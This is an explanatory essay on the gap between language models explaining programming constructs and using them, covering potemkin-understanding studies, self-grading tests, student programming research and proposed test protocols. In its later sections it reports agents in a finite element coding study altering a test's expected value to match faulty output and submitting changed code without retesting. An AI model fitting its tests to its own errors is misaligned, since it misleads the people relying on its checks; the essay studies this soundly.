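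The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required some correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on ten further questions. However, a concept counted as understood only if the model answered all ten correctly, and a model that is right 90% of the time would do that in only about 35% of cases.

### Models that grade their own answers

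A second set of tests needs no human graders. Each of nine models generated five examples and five non-examples of every concept, then classified each text as one or the other in a separate query. The researchers defined incoherence as twice the share of texts whose classification contradicted the original label. It averaged 0.22, or 11% of the texts, and ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

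In this design, the second query can contain the answer, as a sample item from Stanford AIMS Lab shows. GPT-4o wrote a correct non-example of iterated dominance, a method of simplifying a game by removing strategies that are always worse than another. Its text ended by calling the game a non-example, and the second query included that sentence. GPT-4o still got the question wrong, but other models may have looked coherent because they relied on such labels.

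In the more general procedure, a model first answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. If the answer is right, the model writes five related questions and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. It then grades all the answers without being told which ones contain the errors. On average, about 31% of the grades were not the expected ones, which is reported as 0.62 because the score doubles that share.

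Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound on the potemkin rate. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, but the procedure misses any wrong answer the model accepts. The figure also depends on how well the model plants and detects subtle errors. A model that gave perfect answers and accepted everything it graded would miss every planted error and score 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest rate on this test, 0.86, though its incoherence was only 0.09. The test also counts an arithmetic slip the same as a misunderstood concept.

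### Tests of newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the define-then-use test on newer models. The closest follow-up concerns self-grading. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 491 concepts. A model produced something with a required property and then judged whether it had that property. The researchers corrected the rate of agreement *C* for the rate *p* expected by chance:

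$$C_{\text{adj}}=\frac{C-p}{1-p}$$

The corrected agreement was 0.89 when the model had to produce a valid example of a concept and 0.67 when it had to produce an invalid one. For a yes-or-no judgement, these correspond to incoherence scores of 0.11 and 0.33, which average 0.22, the same as in the earlier study. GPT-5.2's own scores, 0.86 and 0.69, give almost the same average incoherence. The concepts and prompts had changed, so models may have improved despite the match, but these models were clearly still inconsistent.

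But a model can be consistent and still wrong. In a medical test, the more self-consistent models were also more likely to repeat mistakes that doctors had identified. Running a model's code is therefore a better test than asking the model whether the code is correct.

Averages can also hide a gap between explaining and doing. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) studied GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini in a simulated market where sellers choose their locations. With one of five prompts, GPT-5-mini described the correct strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried out the correct strategy in 25.9%. *Scaffolding the Strategist* concludes that the gap had closed, but its table gives a gap of 14.8% for this prompt. With 27 cases per prompt, the equal totals and the 14.8% gap are consistent if the model did both correctly in three cases, only described the strategy correctly in four, and only carried it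 out correctly in another four. An experimenter therefore has to record whether the same model both explained and used the same construct correctly, not just compare two totals.

One model's gap also doesn't reliably predict another's. Saxena and colleagues measured gaps ranging from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points on questions about what story characters know and do.

### A protocol for a formal language

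An interpreter can remove most of the grading problems in the potemkin study. An experimenter can give the model six tasks for each construct in a language.

| Task | What the model receives | What decides whether it is right |
|---|---|---|
| State the meaning | the construct's name | a checklist written in advance |
| Recognise valid uses | short pieces of code, half of them valid | a validity checker |
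| Trace a small case | a short program and an input | the interpreter |
| Write a minimal program | a request, and a program that lacks only the rules using this construct | comparison with a reference program |
| Use it in a full game | a request only | comparison with a reference program |
| Review its own code | the request and the code | the result of that comparison |

Only the first task needs a human grader, who shouldn't see the model's code. The checklist should list each point a definition can contain separately, because a correct definition may leave out the point that the writing task requires. The potemkin study graded a definition as right or wrong, so it couldn't detect such an omission.

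The experimenter should compare programs by what they do, because two programs can encode the same game differently. For example, one may store a fact for every lamp that is on, and another may store one for every lamp that is off. The experimenter can try every sequence of moves up to a certain length and check that both games allow the same moves, end at the same time and give the same scores. This works only if the request specifies the names of the players and the moves.

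To find which construct the model misused in a faulty game, the experimenter can replace the rules that use one construct with correct ones and run the game again. If the game now matches the reference, the fault was in those rules. If there are several faults, the experimenter may have to replace more than one group of rules.

For the review, the model should see its code without comments or earlier explanations, so that it can't repeat a verdict it has already given. It should also review programs that passed. Otherwise, a model that reports errors in every program would look like an excellent reviewer.

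Another writing task could test whether the model can adapt code to a change. *Improving Code Understanding in Large Language Models through Concept-Aware Consistency Learning* (2025) treats understanding a programming concept as the ability to rewrite the later lines that a change to one part of a program affects and leave the others alone. A model that had memorised a standard solution might write the original program correctly but fail to adapt it.

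Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the experiment should write the requests. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a study of models that clean up code recovered from compiled programs, recommends this because researchers who expect a failure may unintentionally write requests that are too hard. People who know the language should do the same tasks, to provide the baseline that the potemkin study lacks.

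### Controls

These tasks can show that a model misuses a construct it explains correctly, but not why. Each control below changes one condition to test a possible cause.

| Control | What it can isolate |
|---|---|
| The same game in Python | difficulty with the game itself |
| Unrelated working programs in the prompt | lack of practice in the language |
| A new name for the keyword | habits attached to the old name |
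| The definition restated in the prompt | knowledge that the model has but doesn't use |
| A fresh session for every task | the influence of earlier answers |
| Repeated samples of the same task | occasional slips, as opposed to a consistent error |
| The same construct in longer programs | slips that accumulate with length |

The Python version has to require the same reasoning. If a program updates a list of lamps in place, Python keeps the untouched lamps on automatically, so success says little about persistence rules. A better task is to write a function that builds the set of lit lamps from nothing after each move, without copying the old set. A model could then make the same mistake as in GDL:

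```
def lamps_after(lit, toggled):
    new = set()
    if toggled not in lit:
        new.add(toggled)
    return new
```

If lamp a is on and the player toggles b, this function returns only b. If a model makes this mistake in Python too, its trouble working out what should last isn't limited to GDL.

If the experimenter renames a keyword, the prompt has to define the new word, and any improvement might come from the definition rather than the new name. The experimenter should therefore compare this condition with one that keeps the old keyword and restates its definition. A program can change the keyword back before running the code. New names can also make a task harder for reasons unrelated to habit, as in the experiments with unfamiliar symbols, so a fall in accuracy is harder to interpret than a rise.

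A test that restates the definition in the prompt also needs a control, such as the neutral passage of the same length that Li and colleagues used. The prompt should repeat the model's own definition word for word, because a better definition might teach the model something new.

Each task should normally start in a fresh session. If the model explains the construct and writes the program in the same conversation, the explanation acts as a reminder and may hide a gap that would appear in ordinary use. Running the tasks both ways shows how much the explanation helps.

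An experimenter can measure how often an error occurs by sampling the model repeatedly on the same task. But 20 runs without an error don't rule out a substantial error rate, because a model that fails 14% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing all 20. Repeated samples of one task also give no information about other tasks, so they can't replace testing on 20 different tasks.

A result should also hold for new tasks of the same kind. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) reran an earlier experiment on 100 newly generated games with the original configuration. The effect was 0.053, down from 0.070, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers separately measured how much the result changed when they rebuilt the configuration but used the same model on the same day. An experimenter who changes the games and the prompt together can't tell which caused a different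 result.

To separate slips from lack of ability, the experimenter can keep the construct the same and vary the program around it. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) does something similar with arithmetic. It gives models a complete procedure and varies the number of steps and how far each step depends on earlier ones.

These controls measure only a model's behavior. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a language model's output comes from many mechanisms working in parallel, and that competing signals can override a sound one. If a reminder fails, the model may still contain a sound procedure that something else overrides, which is another reason the result is ambiguous.

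### Two failure rates

Suppose an experimenter asks a model to explain each of a language's 50 constructs and gives it four writing tasks per construct. The model explains 47 constructs correctly and three wrongly.

| Explanation | Writing tasks | Failures | Failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (47 constructs) | 188 | 60 | 32% | 26–39% |
| Wrong (3 constructs) | 12 | 5 | 42% | 19–68% |

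The 32% is how often the model fails to use a construct it has explained correctly. To find out whether a correct explanation makes success more likely, the experimenter needs to compare that rate with the failure rate for constructs the model explained wrongly. If the second rate were 95%, a correct explanation would be a useful sign that the code will work, even though the model would still fail about a third of the time after giving one. If both rates were 32%, a correct explanation wouldn't help predict whether the code would work.

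In this example, the rates differ by ten percentage points, but 12 tasks are far too few to show that the difference is real. If one of the five failures had been a success, the second rate would have been 33%, almost the same as the first. If the true failure rate were 32% for both groups, five or more failures in 12 tasks would occur about a third of the time.

The table also overstates how much information the tasks provide. Four tasks about one construct tend to succeed or fail together, so they tell us less than four tasks about different constructs. If there are *m* tasks per construct and their results have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* tasks carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

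$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 188 tasks are worth about 75 independent ones, and the 12 tasks are worth about five.

An experimenter would need about 360 independent tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 32% and 42%. Few languages contain enough constructs that a good model explains wrongly to fill one of the groups. The researchers in the potemkin study couldn't have made this comparison reliably either, because only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong and they had one generated example for each.

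Weaker models would supply more wrong explanations, but pooling their results with those of stronger models would be misleading. Weaker models are probably worse at both explaining constructs and writing code, so wrong explanations would go with faulty code even if a model's explanation of a construct didn't predict whether that model could use it. Researchers therefore have to compare explanations with code within each model before averaging across models. Harder constructs cause a similar problem, since a model may both explain and use them badly.

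### Testing `next`

The checklist for the GDL keyword `next` should contain three points: `next(F)` means that F will hold in the following position, a fact holds there only if some `next` rule derives it, and the keyword may appear only as the head of a rule. Many short definitions give only the first. If a model's definition leaves out the second, the experimenter can ask what happens to a fact that no `next` rule derives. A model that answers wrongly lacks the knowledge it needs, so a missing persistence rule in its code wouldn't show that it misused something it understood.

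The experimenter could test recognition by showing the model `next(step(2)) :- true(step(1))`, which is valid, and `win :- next(on(a))`, which is invalid because `next` appears in the body.

The tracing task can use both the faulty and the corrected description of the two-lamp game, which give different results when lamp a is on and the player toggles b. The prompt should tell the model to apply the rules exactly as written, even if they look mistaken. A model that still leaves both lamps on in the faulty version is probably simulating the game the author meant to write, as Gemini 2.5 Pro may have done with *farmers*.

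For the minimal program, the model receives the two-lamp game without its `next` rules. The comparison should cover sequences of at least two moves, to catch the unconditional rule that keeps every lit lamp on. If the player toggles a and then b, only b should be on and the game should continue, but that rule makes the game end after the second move.

The experimenter can then ask the model to add a move called `reset` that turns off every lamp. The persistence rule now needs another exception:

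```
next(on(L)) :- true(on(L)) & ~does(p, toggle(L)) & ~does(p, reset)
```

A model that adds the move but leaves the old persistence rule unchanged produces a game where `reset` does nothing.

The full game should contain some facts that last and others that don't. In a two-player version, for example, the lamps stay on but the turn passes after every move. A model that has learned only to "add persistence" might write `next(F) :- true(F)`, which also carries over the old turn. Comparing the legal moves would reveal the error.

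Suppose a model gets all three points of the definition right and traces both versions of the lamp game correctly, but leaves out the persistence rule in 18 of 20 minimal programs. If it writes the matching Python function correctly every time, it can work out which lamps should stay on, and the problem is in writing GDL. If repeating its own definition in the prompt reduces the failures to two in 20, the model most likely had the knowledge but didn't use it. If the definition makes no difference but two unrelated GDL games in the prompt do, lack of practice is the more likely cause. The model may also improve by copying a persistence rule from those games, so their rules should differ in form from the one the lamps need.

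The errors would instead suggest slips if the model left out the persistence rule in only two of 20 minimal programs but omitted at least one such rule in 11 or 12 of 20 full games. If a full game has eight kinds of fact that need persistence rules, and the model forgets each with a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one omission is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The length of full games would then be enough to explain their higher failure rate.

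## What a correct explanation is evidence of

Most people who ask a model for code don't run controlled tests on it. They have to decide how far to trust the program from the code itself and perhaps an explanation. The explanation may say what a construct means, for example that only facts derived by a `next` rule will hold in the following position. Or it may say why the model's code is right, for example that the two-lamp game works because toggling a lamp that is off turns it on. Both statements are true, but both could accompany the faulty version of the game, in which lamp a goes out when the player toggles b.

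An explanation is evidence of an ability only to the extent that models with the ability give such explanations more often than models without it.

### How much a definition should change an estimate

Let *A* mean that a model can use a construct, say by getting it right in at least nine of ten new programs, and let *E* be a piece of evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the new odds as the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

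$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(\text{not }A\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid\text{not }A)}$$

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose someone is 60% confident that a model can use the keyword `next`, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Models that can use `next` define it well 98% of the time. Models that can't use it still define it well 90% of the time, because good definitions are common in their training text. An execution test, in which an interpreter runs the model's code on well-chosen cases, is much harder to pass without the ability. Models that can use `next` pass 95% of the time, compared with 10% for models that can't use it.

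| Evidence | Likelihood with the ability | Likelihood without it | Ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good definition | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 62% |
| Bad definition | 2% | 10% | 0.20 | 23% |
| Passed execution test | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 93% |
| Failed execution test | 5% | 90% | 0.06 | 8% |

A correct definition hardly changes the estimated probability that a model can use the construct, but an incorrect one lowers it a lot, because incorrect definitions are five times as common among models that can't use the construct as among those that can. Asking for a definition is therefore an easy way to identify some of the models that will fail, but it does little to identify those that will succeed.

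This doesn't depend much on the exact numbers, as long as nearly all definitions are good. The probability of the ability given a good definition can't exceed a simple limit:

$$P(A\mid E)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }E)}{P(E)}\le\frac{P(A)}{P(E)}$$

In the potemkin study, Mancoridis and colleagues judged 94.2% of the models' definitions correct. If the models could use 60% of the concepts, knowing that a model had defined a concept correctly would raise the chance that it could use that concept from 60% to at most 64% (0.60/0.942). The chance would reach 64% only if the models could use none of the concepts they defined wrongly.

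The 93% confidence after a passed test depends on how good the test is. If the test only checks whether the player can win the two-lamp game, a program that keeps every lit lamp on forever will pass. If 60% of models without the ability passed such a test, passing it would raise confidence only to 70%.

### When a model explains its own code

An explanation of a particular program can be better evidence than a definition, since the model can't take it from a manual, if it includes a prediction that could turn out wrong. For example, one run of the faulty game refutes the prediction "If a is on and the player toggles b, both lamps will be on." A general assurance that the rules handle toggling correctly predicts very little.

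An explanation of code also has a weakness that a definition lacks, because it can come from the same misunderstanding as the code. The best evidence of this concerns checks that models wrote for their own programs. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave models 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a method that divides an object into small elements to calculate, for example, how it bends under a load. In one part of the study, six models worked as agents that could run and revise their code. One of the two agent systems accepted a program only if the agent's latest run had ended without an error. Agents submitted 501 programs through this system, and 146 (29%) failed the researchers' tests. A successful last run was therefore poor evidence that a program was correct, because the failing programs had one too.

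The researchers then examined all 249 wrong programs from the two systems. In 28.5% of them, the agent's tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with its code. This percentage is approximate because language models classified the cases, and the three initial judges agreed completely on only 104. In one task, Kimi K3 misread what a material parameter meant and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results for its tests. In another, it had the right expected value, but changed it to match its program's incorrect output. A written justification would be even easier to fit to faulty code than a test, because it is never run.

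A model's account of how it wrote its code is even weaker evidence. The experiment with 36 + 59 showed that a model can describe the school method of addition after getting the answer another way.

### Students who explain, trace and write

Teachers have long used explanations to judge whether students can program, and several studies have measured how well this works. *Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills* (Lister, Fidge and Teague, 2009) analysed the exam answers of 146 students at the end of a first course in Python. The students had to say what three pieces of code print, explain the purpose of four functions in plain English, and write a program that finds the elements occurring exactly twice in a list. Each explanation had to summarise what the function does, for example that it checks whether a list is sorted.

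| Good explanations out of 4 | Wrote a good program | Did not | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39 | 17 | 70% |
| 3 | 26 | 21 | 55% |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 33% |
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 20% |

Based on the study's percentages, 78 students wrote a good program and 68 didn't. Of the 78, 39 gave four good explanations, compared with 17 of the 68. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, which would raise a 60% prior to 75%. This is higher than the hypothetical 62% for a model's definition, but far below the 93% for an execution test. Failure was more informative than success in students, too. Only 2 of the 22 students who got at most one tracing question right wrote a good program.

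Part of what students' explanations reveal also shows up in their tracing. Three or more good explanations have a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 among all the students, but only about 1.2 among those who traced at least two pieces of code correctly. *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming* (Lopez, Whalley and colleagues, 2008), an earlier study of 38 students learning Java, reports a correlation of 0.56 between explaining and writing. Explaining alone accounted for 31% of the variation in writing scores, tracing loops alone for 39%, and the two together for 46%, so explaining added only about seven percentage points beyond tracing.

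To answer these explanation questions, the students had to work out what unfamiliar code does, which is different from defining a keyword. The Java exam also had a question closer to a definition, in which students matched seven terms, such as "constructor" and "overloading", to their meanings. They averaged 75% on it and 37% on the writing questions. So people also recognise definitions of constructs much better than they write programs, though matching terms is easier than writing, and the questions didn't cover the same constructs.

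In *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022) found that none of these skills was a strict prerequisite for another. They used results from more than 600 students taking four exams to compare 151 possible ways in which the skills could lead to writing. A simplified version of the order that Lopez and colleagues had proposed ranked between 9th and 125th, depending on the exam. The skills were so strongly correlated that the researchers couldn't tell from the data which came first.

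The correlations also compare different students, and students who have studied more will usually both explain and write code better. The student figures are therefore a poor guide to whether one model that explains a construct correctly will also use it correctly. Pooled results from strong and weak models have the same problem.

People also misjudge their own explanations. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment in which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question about each mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated themselves again. Their ratings tended to fall after they tried to explain. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as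 cooking pasta.

Writing an explanation exposed what these participants didn't know, because people find it hard to describe a mechanism they don't understand. A language model that has learned from thousands of explanations may not have this difficulty, so asking it to explain `next` exposes much less of what it doesn't understand.

### Knowing how and knowing that

These cases fit a distinction that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. A boy who can recite the rules of chess but can't make the permitted moves doesn't know how to play. Another boy may play correctly without being able to state the rules, because he learned the game by watching.

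Ryle argued against the view that people act intelligently by first thinking of a rule and then applying it. A person can choose and apply a rule well or badly. If doing this well required first thinking of another rule, that rule would require yet another, and nobody could ever begin. Similarly, a model that can define `next` still has to work out which facts in a new game should persist, because the definition doesn't specify them.

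A correct definition doesn't guarantee correct use, even if, as some philosophers argue, knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a particular way of riding is a way for you to ride, provided you grasp this in a practical manner. On their account, a person can still know many true sentences about bicycles without knowing how to ride one.

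Ryle thought that a single bullseye doesn't prove a marksman's skill. To rule out luck, we would look at the marksman's other shots, how they explain them, and what advice they give to others. Explanations are therefore evidence of knowing how, alongside performance. But explaining is itself a skill, which a language model has practised on a great deal of text, and the model may have had much less practice at writing GDL.

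### Models that produce what they can't judge

The gap can also run the other way. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by West and colleagues, proposes that models learn to produce expert-like work without the understanding that a person would need to produce it. If *g* measures how well someone performs a task *t* and *u* measures how well they understand such work, the hypothesis is

$$g(\text{human},t)=g(\text{model},t)\ \Longrightarrow\ u(\text{human},t)-u(\text{model},t)>\varepsilon$$

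If a person and a model produce equally good work, the person should understand it noticeably better. To test this, researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write answers to tasks from 13 language datasets and, separately, choose the right answer from a list. On ten of the datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. On a summarisation task, GPT-4 always picked the correct summary when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

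The researchers also asked the models questions about texts the models had written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design. For this part of the study, the researchers assumed that people could answer simple questions about their own writing and didn't measure how often people fail. Writing an answer also differs from choosing one from a list, since many written answers can be acceptable but only one option counts as right. The models are from 2023, and the tasks didn't involve code.

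If the reverse gap occurs in programming, a bad explanation is weaker evidence than the earlier table suggests. The table assumes that models that can use a construct almost always explain it well. If they did so only 90% of the time, the same rate as models that can't use it, neither a good nor a bad explanation would change the estimate.

### Stronger models

The finite element study shows that a recent model's ability to write code can differ widely from its ability to check it. In an experiment separate from their work with agents, Hamdi and colleagues had 15 models write programs, and separately write tests for such programs, without running anything. A test succeeded if it accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones the researchers had prepared. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct programs, at 87.1%, but 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct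 programs 54.1% of the time but came third at testing, with 74.3%. GPT-6 Astra did well at both, with 82.4% and 82.6%.

Each model's two percentages come from different scoring systems, so the difference between them means little, but the rankings clearly differ. Of the 2026 studies, this one applies best to game languages, because a computer judged the results and the models had detailed specifications. However, writing a test requires stating exactly what a program should do in particular cases, which is closer to predicting what happens to lamp a than to explaining a construct such as `next`.

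In a study of personal advice, the gap was much smaller in the strongest model. For *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 requests for help from people whose circumstances rule out the obvious solutions. In one, a student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban that she doesn't mention. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 5 on whether it reflected the person's situation (comprehension) and whether the person could act on the advice (capability). All 15 models scored lower on capability than on comprehension, by an average of 24%. The table shows five of them.

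| Model | Comprehension | Capability | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 0.24 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.09 | 3.60 | 0.49 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.07 | 3.02 | 1.05 | 26% |
| Llama | 2.59 | 1.62 | 0.97 | 37% |
| LFM2-24B | 2.11 | 1.51 | 0.60 | 28% |

The relative drop was between 28% and 37% for the four weakest models, but the gap in points was widest for some models in the middle, such as Gemini 3 Flash. LFM2-24B's comprehension of the situations was so low that its score had less room to drop. The two Gemini models are the most interesting comparison because their comprehension was almost identical but their capability differed by more than half a point, a difference that comprehension scores alone would not have shown.

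The hidden circumstances resemble the lamp that stays on, since the request mentions neither. Otherwise the results transfer poorly to code, because no interpreter checked the advice and the judge scored comprehension and capability from the same reply, without a separate explanation from the models. Safety also didn't improve at the same rate as capability. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.76 for tone but only 3.08 for the safety of its advice, about the same safety score as Kimi K2.6, whose advice was much less practical. A well-phrased reply was therefore weak evidence that its advice was safe to follow.

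Increasing a model's size doesn't necessarily close the gap. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We?*, had models write full reports on 97 problems from a Chinese postgraduate contest in mathematical modelling, and scored each stage. The models did best at identifying and formulating the problem, then steadily worse as they moved on to solving it, writing code and analysing the results. In the Qwen2.5 family, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters improved the early stages but did little for the later ones, so the difference between them grew.

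These models date from 2024 and 2025, and models can improve in ways other than getting larger. The later stages may also just be harder, and they inherit mistakes from the earlier ones. The study's introduction reports scores of 2 to 3 for code and validation, but its results section reports about 5 or below for the later stages. Its evidence is more relevant to writing whole games than to using a single construct.

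Together, the studies suggest that the gap can be small in strong models, at least on some tasks, but that it doesn't shrink in step with general ability. None of them tested game description languages (GDLs), so they can't show how often the newest models misuse a GDL keyword they can define.

### Whether such failures show a lack of understanding

When a model defines a construct correctly and then misuses it, some people conclude that it never understood the construct. Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate this reasoning with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor may suspect that the student cheated or memorised the answers. The same suspicion would be reasonable if a model defined `next` correctly but failed almost every new task that needed it.

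The argument is weaker when failures occur only in certain situations. People often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that psychologists attribute this error to a misleading shortcut that people rely on in some contexts, not to an inability to reason about combined probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro's handling of *farmers* may be a similar case, since it simulated the game as though the missing rules were there but could name them when asked.

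A second view is that understanding comes in parts and degrees. A model could know what `next` means, be able to trace it, and not yet know how to write the persistence rules for a new game. The students' results fit this view, since five of them explained code well although they had traced only one piece correctly. Grzankowski and colleagues defend a related position about minds in general. They think it can be reasonable to say that a model knows or believes something, subject to later evidence, as long as the words don't imply anything as demanding as conscious experience. But partial understanding can be made to fit any result, so the description is useful only if we specify in advance which tasks the model will fail.

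On a third view, the model has the ability but performs unreliably. The finite element study measured this by giving agents five attempts at each task and estimating two probabilities from the results, that at least one of three attempts succeeds and that all three do. If *c* of the five attempts succeeded, the second estimate is the share of all possible groups of three that contain only successes:

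$$\widehat{P}(\text{all three succeed})=\binom{c}{3}\bigg/\binom{5}{3}$$

If a model succeeds in three of five attempts, the chance that three attempts picked from those five all succeeded is only 10%, although any three would include at least one success. In one of the agent systems, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but a 77.1% chance of succeeding every time. For most of these tasks, it would be wrong to say that the model couldn't do them. But on one task, involving the mathematical functions that describe a bending plate, the 15 models succeeded in only 4 of 75 attempts without tools, which looks more like a missing ability.

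Each of the three views can be right about different models and constructs. Which view applies affects whether repeated attempts help. The user of an unreliable model can ask for several programs and keep one that passes good tests, but if the model lacks the ability, more attempts will mostly produce more faulty programs.

### What to ask for and what to run

An explanation can be useful even when it is weak evidence of whether the code works. It shows how the model interpreted the request, which may be hard to tell from the code. It can also point to likely errors. For example, if a model describes only what a toggle changes in its lamp game, a reader has reason to check for missing persistence rules.

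Testers can also write tests from a model's explanation. If the explanation includes the claim that toggling one lamp leaves the others unchanged, a tester can check that in one move. But a tester who bases every test on the explanation will miss its errors, so some expected results have to come from a person who knows the game or from a separate reference program.

A clear explanation can also lead readers to overestimate their own understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may believe they know something because they can easily get it from an AI system, or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. Readers can easily check whether they have understood the rules by predicting the result of a move before running it.

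Anyone using a game written in GDL should run a validity checker and then the game itself before trusting it. A program can test a small game completely. With *n* lamps, there are 2<sup>n</sup> positions and *n* possible toggles in each, so a game with ten lamps has at most 10,240 cases. The program can compare the game's result in each case with that of a short reference function that flips one lamp and leaves the rest unchanged. For larger games, the user has to select cases, including some where a fact should stay true after a move and some where it should stop being true.

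The choice of test cases matters because agents in the finite element study often chose ones that were too easy. Inadequate test coverage contributed to 73.1% of the wrong submissions the researchers examined. GPT-5.6 Sol tested one program only on a perfect cube, and the program then failed on a distorted shape. Testing a lamp game with only one lamp would be the same kind of mistake.

A second model can help if it works from the specification and doesn't see the first model's code. Hamdi and colleagues tried this with GPT-6 Astra as the programmer and Claude Fable 5.1 as the tester. Fable could run each program but not read its source, and only Fable could approve a submission. The pair had an estimated 88.8% chance of succeeding in all of three attempts, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each wrote the program alone in a single response. Fable worked well as the tester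 even though half of its tests had failed in the earlier comparison, perhaps because it could now run its tests and revise them. The researchers didn't compare the pair with a single agent given the same amount of computation, so the extra computation may account for part of the improvement.

Finally, the tests have to run on the version of the code that people will use. In 15 of the 249 failed submissions, the agent changed its program after testing it and submitted the new version without testing it again. GPT-5.6 Luna did this with a program that tracks how much a material has permanently deformed, and the program then returned a negative total.
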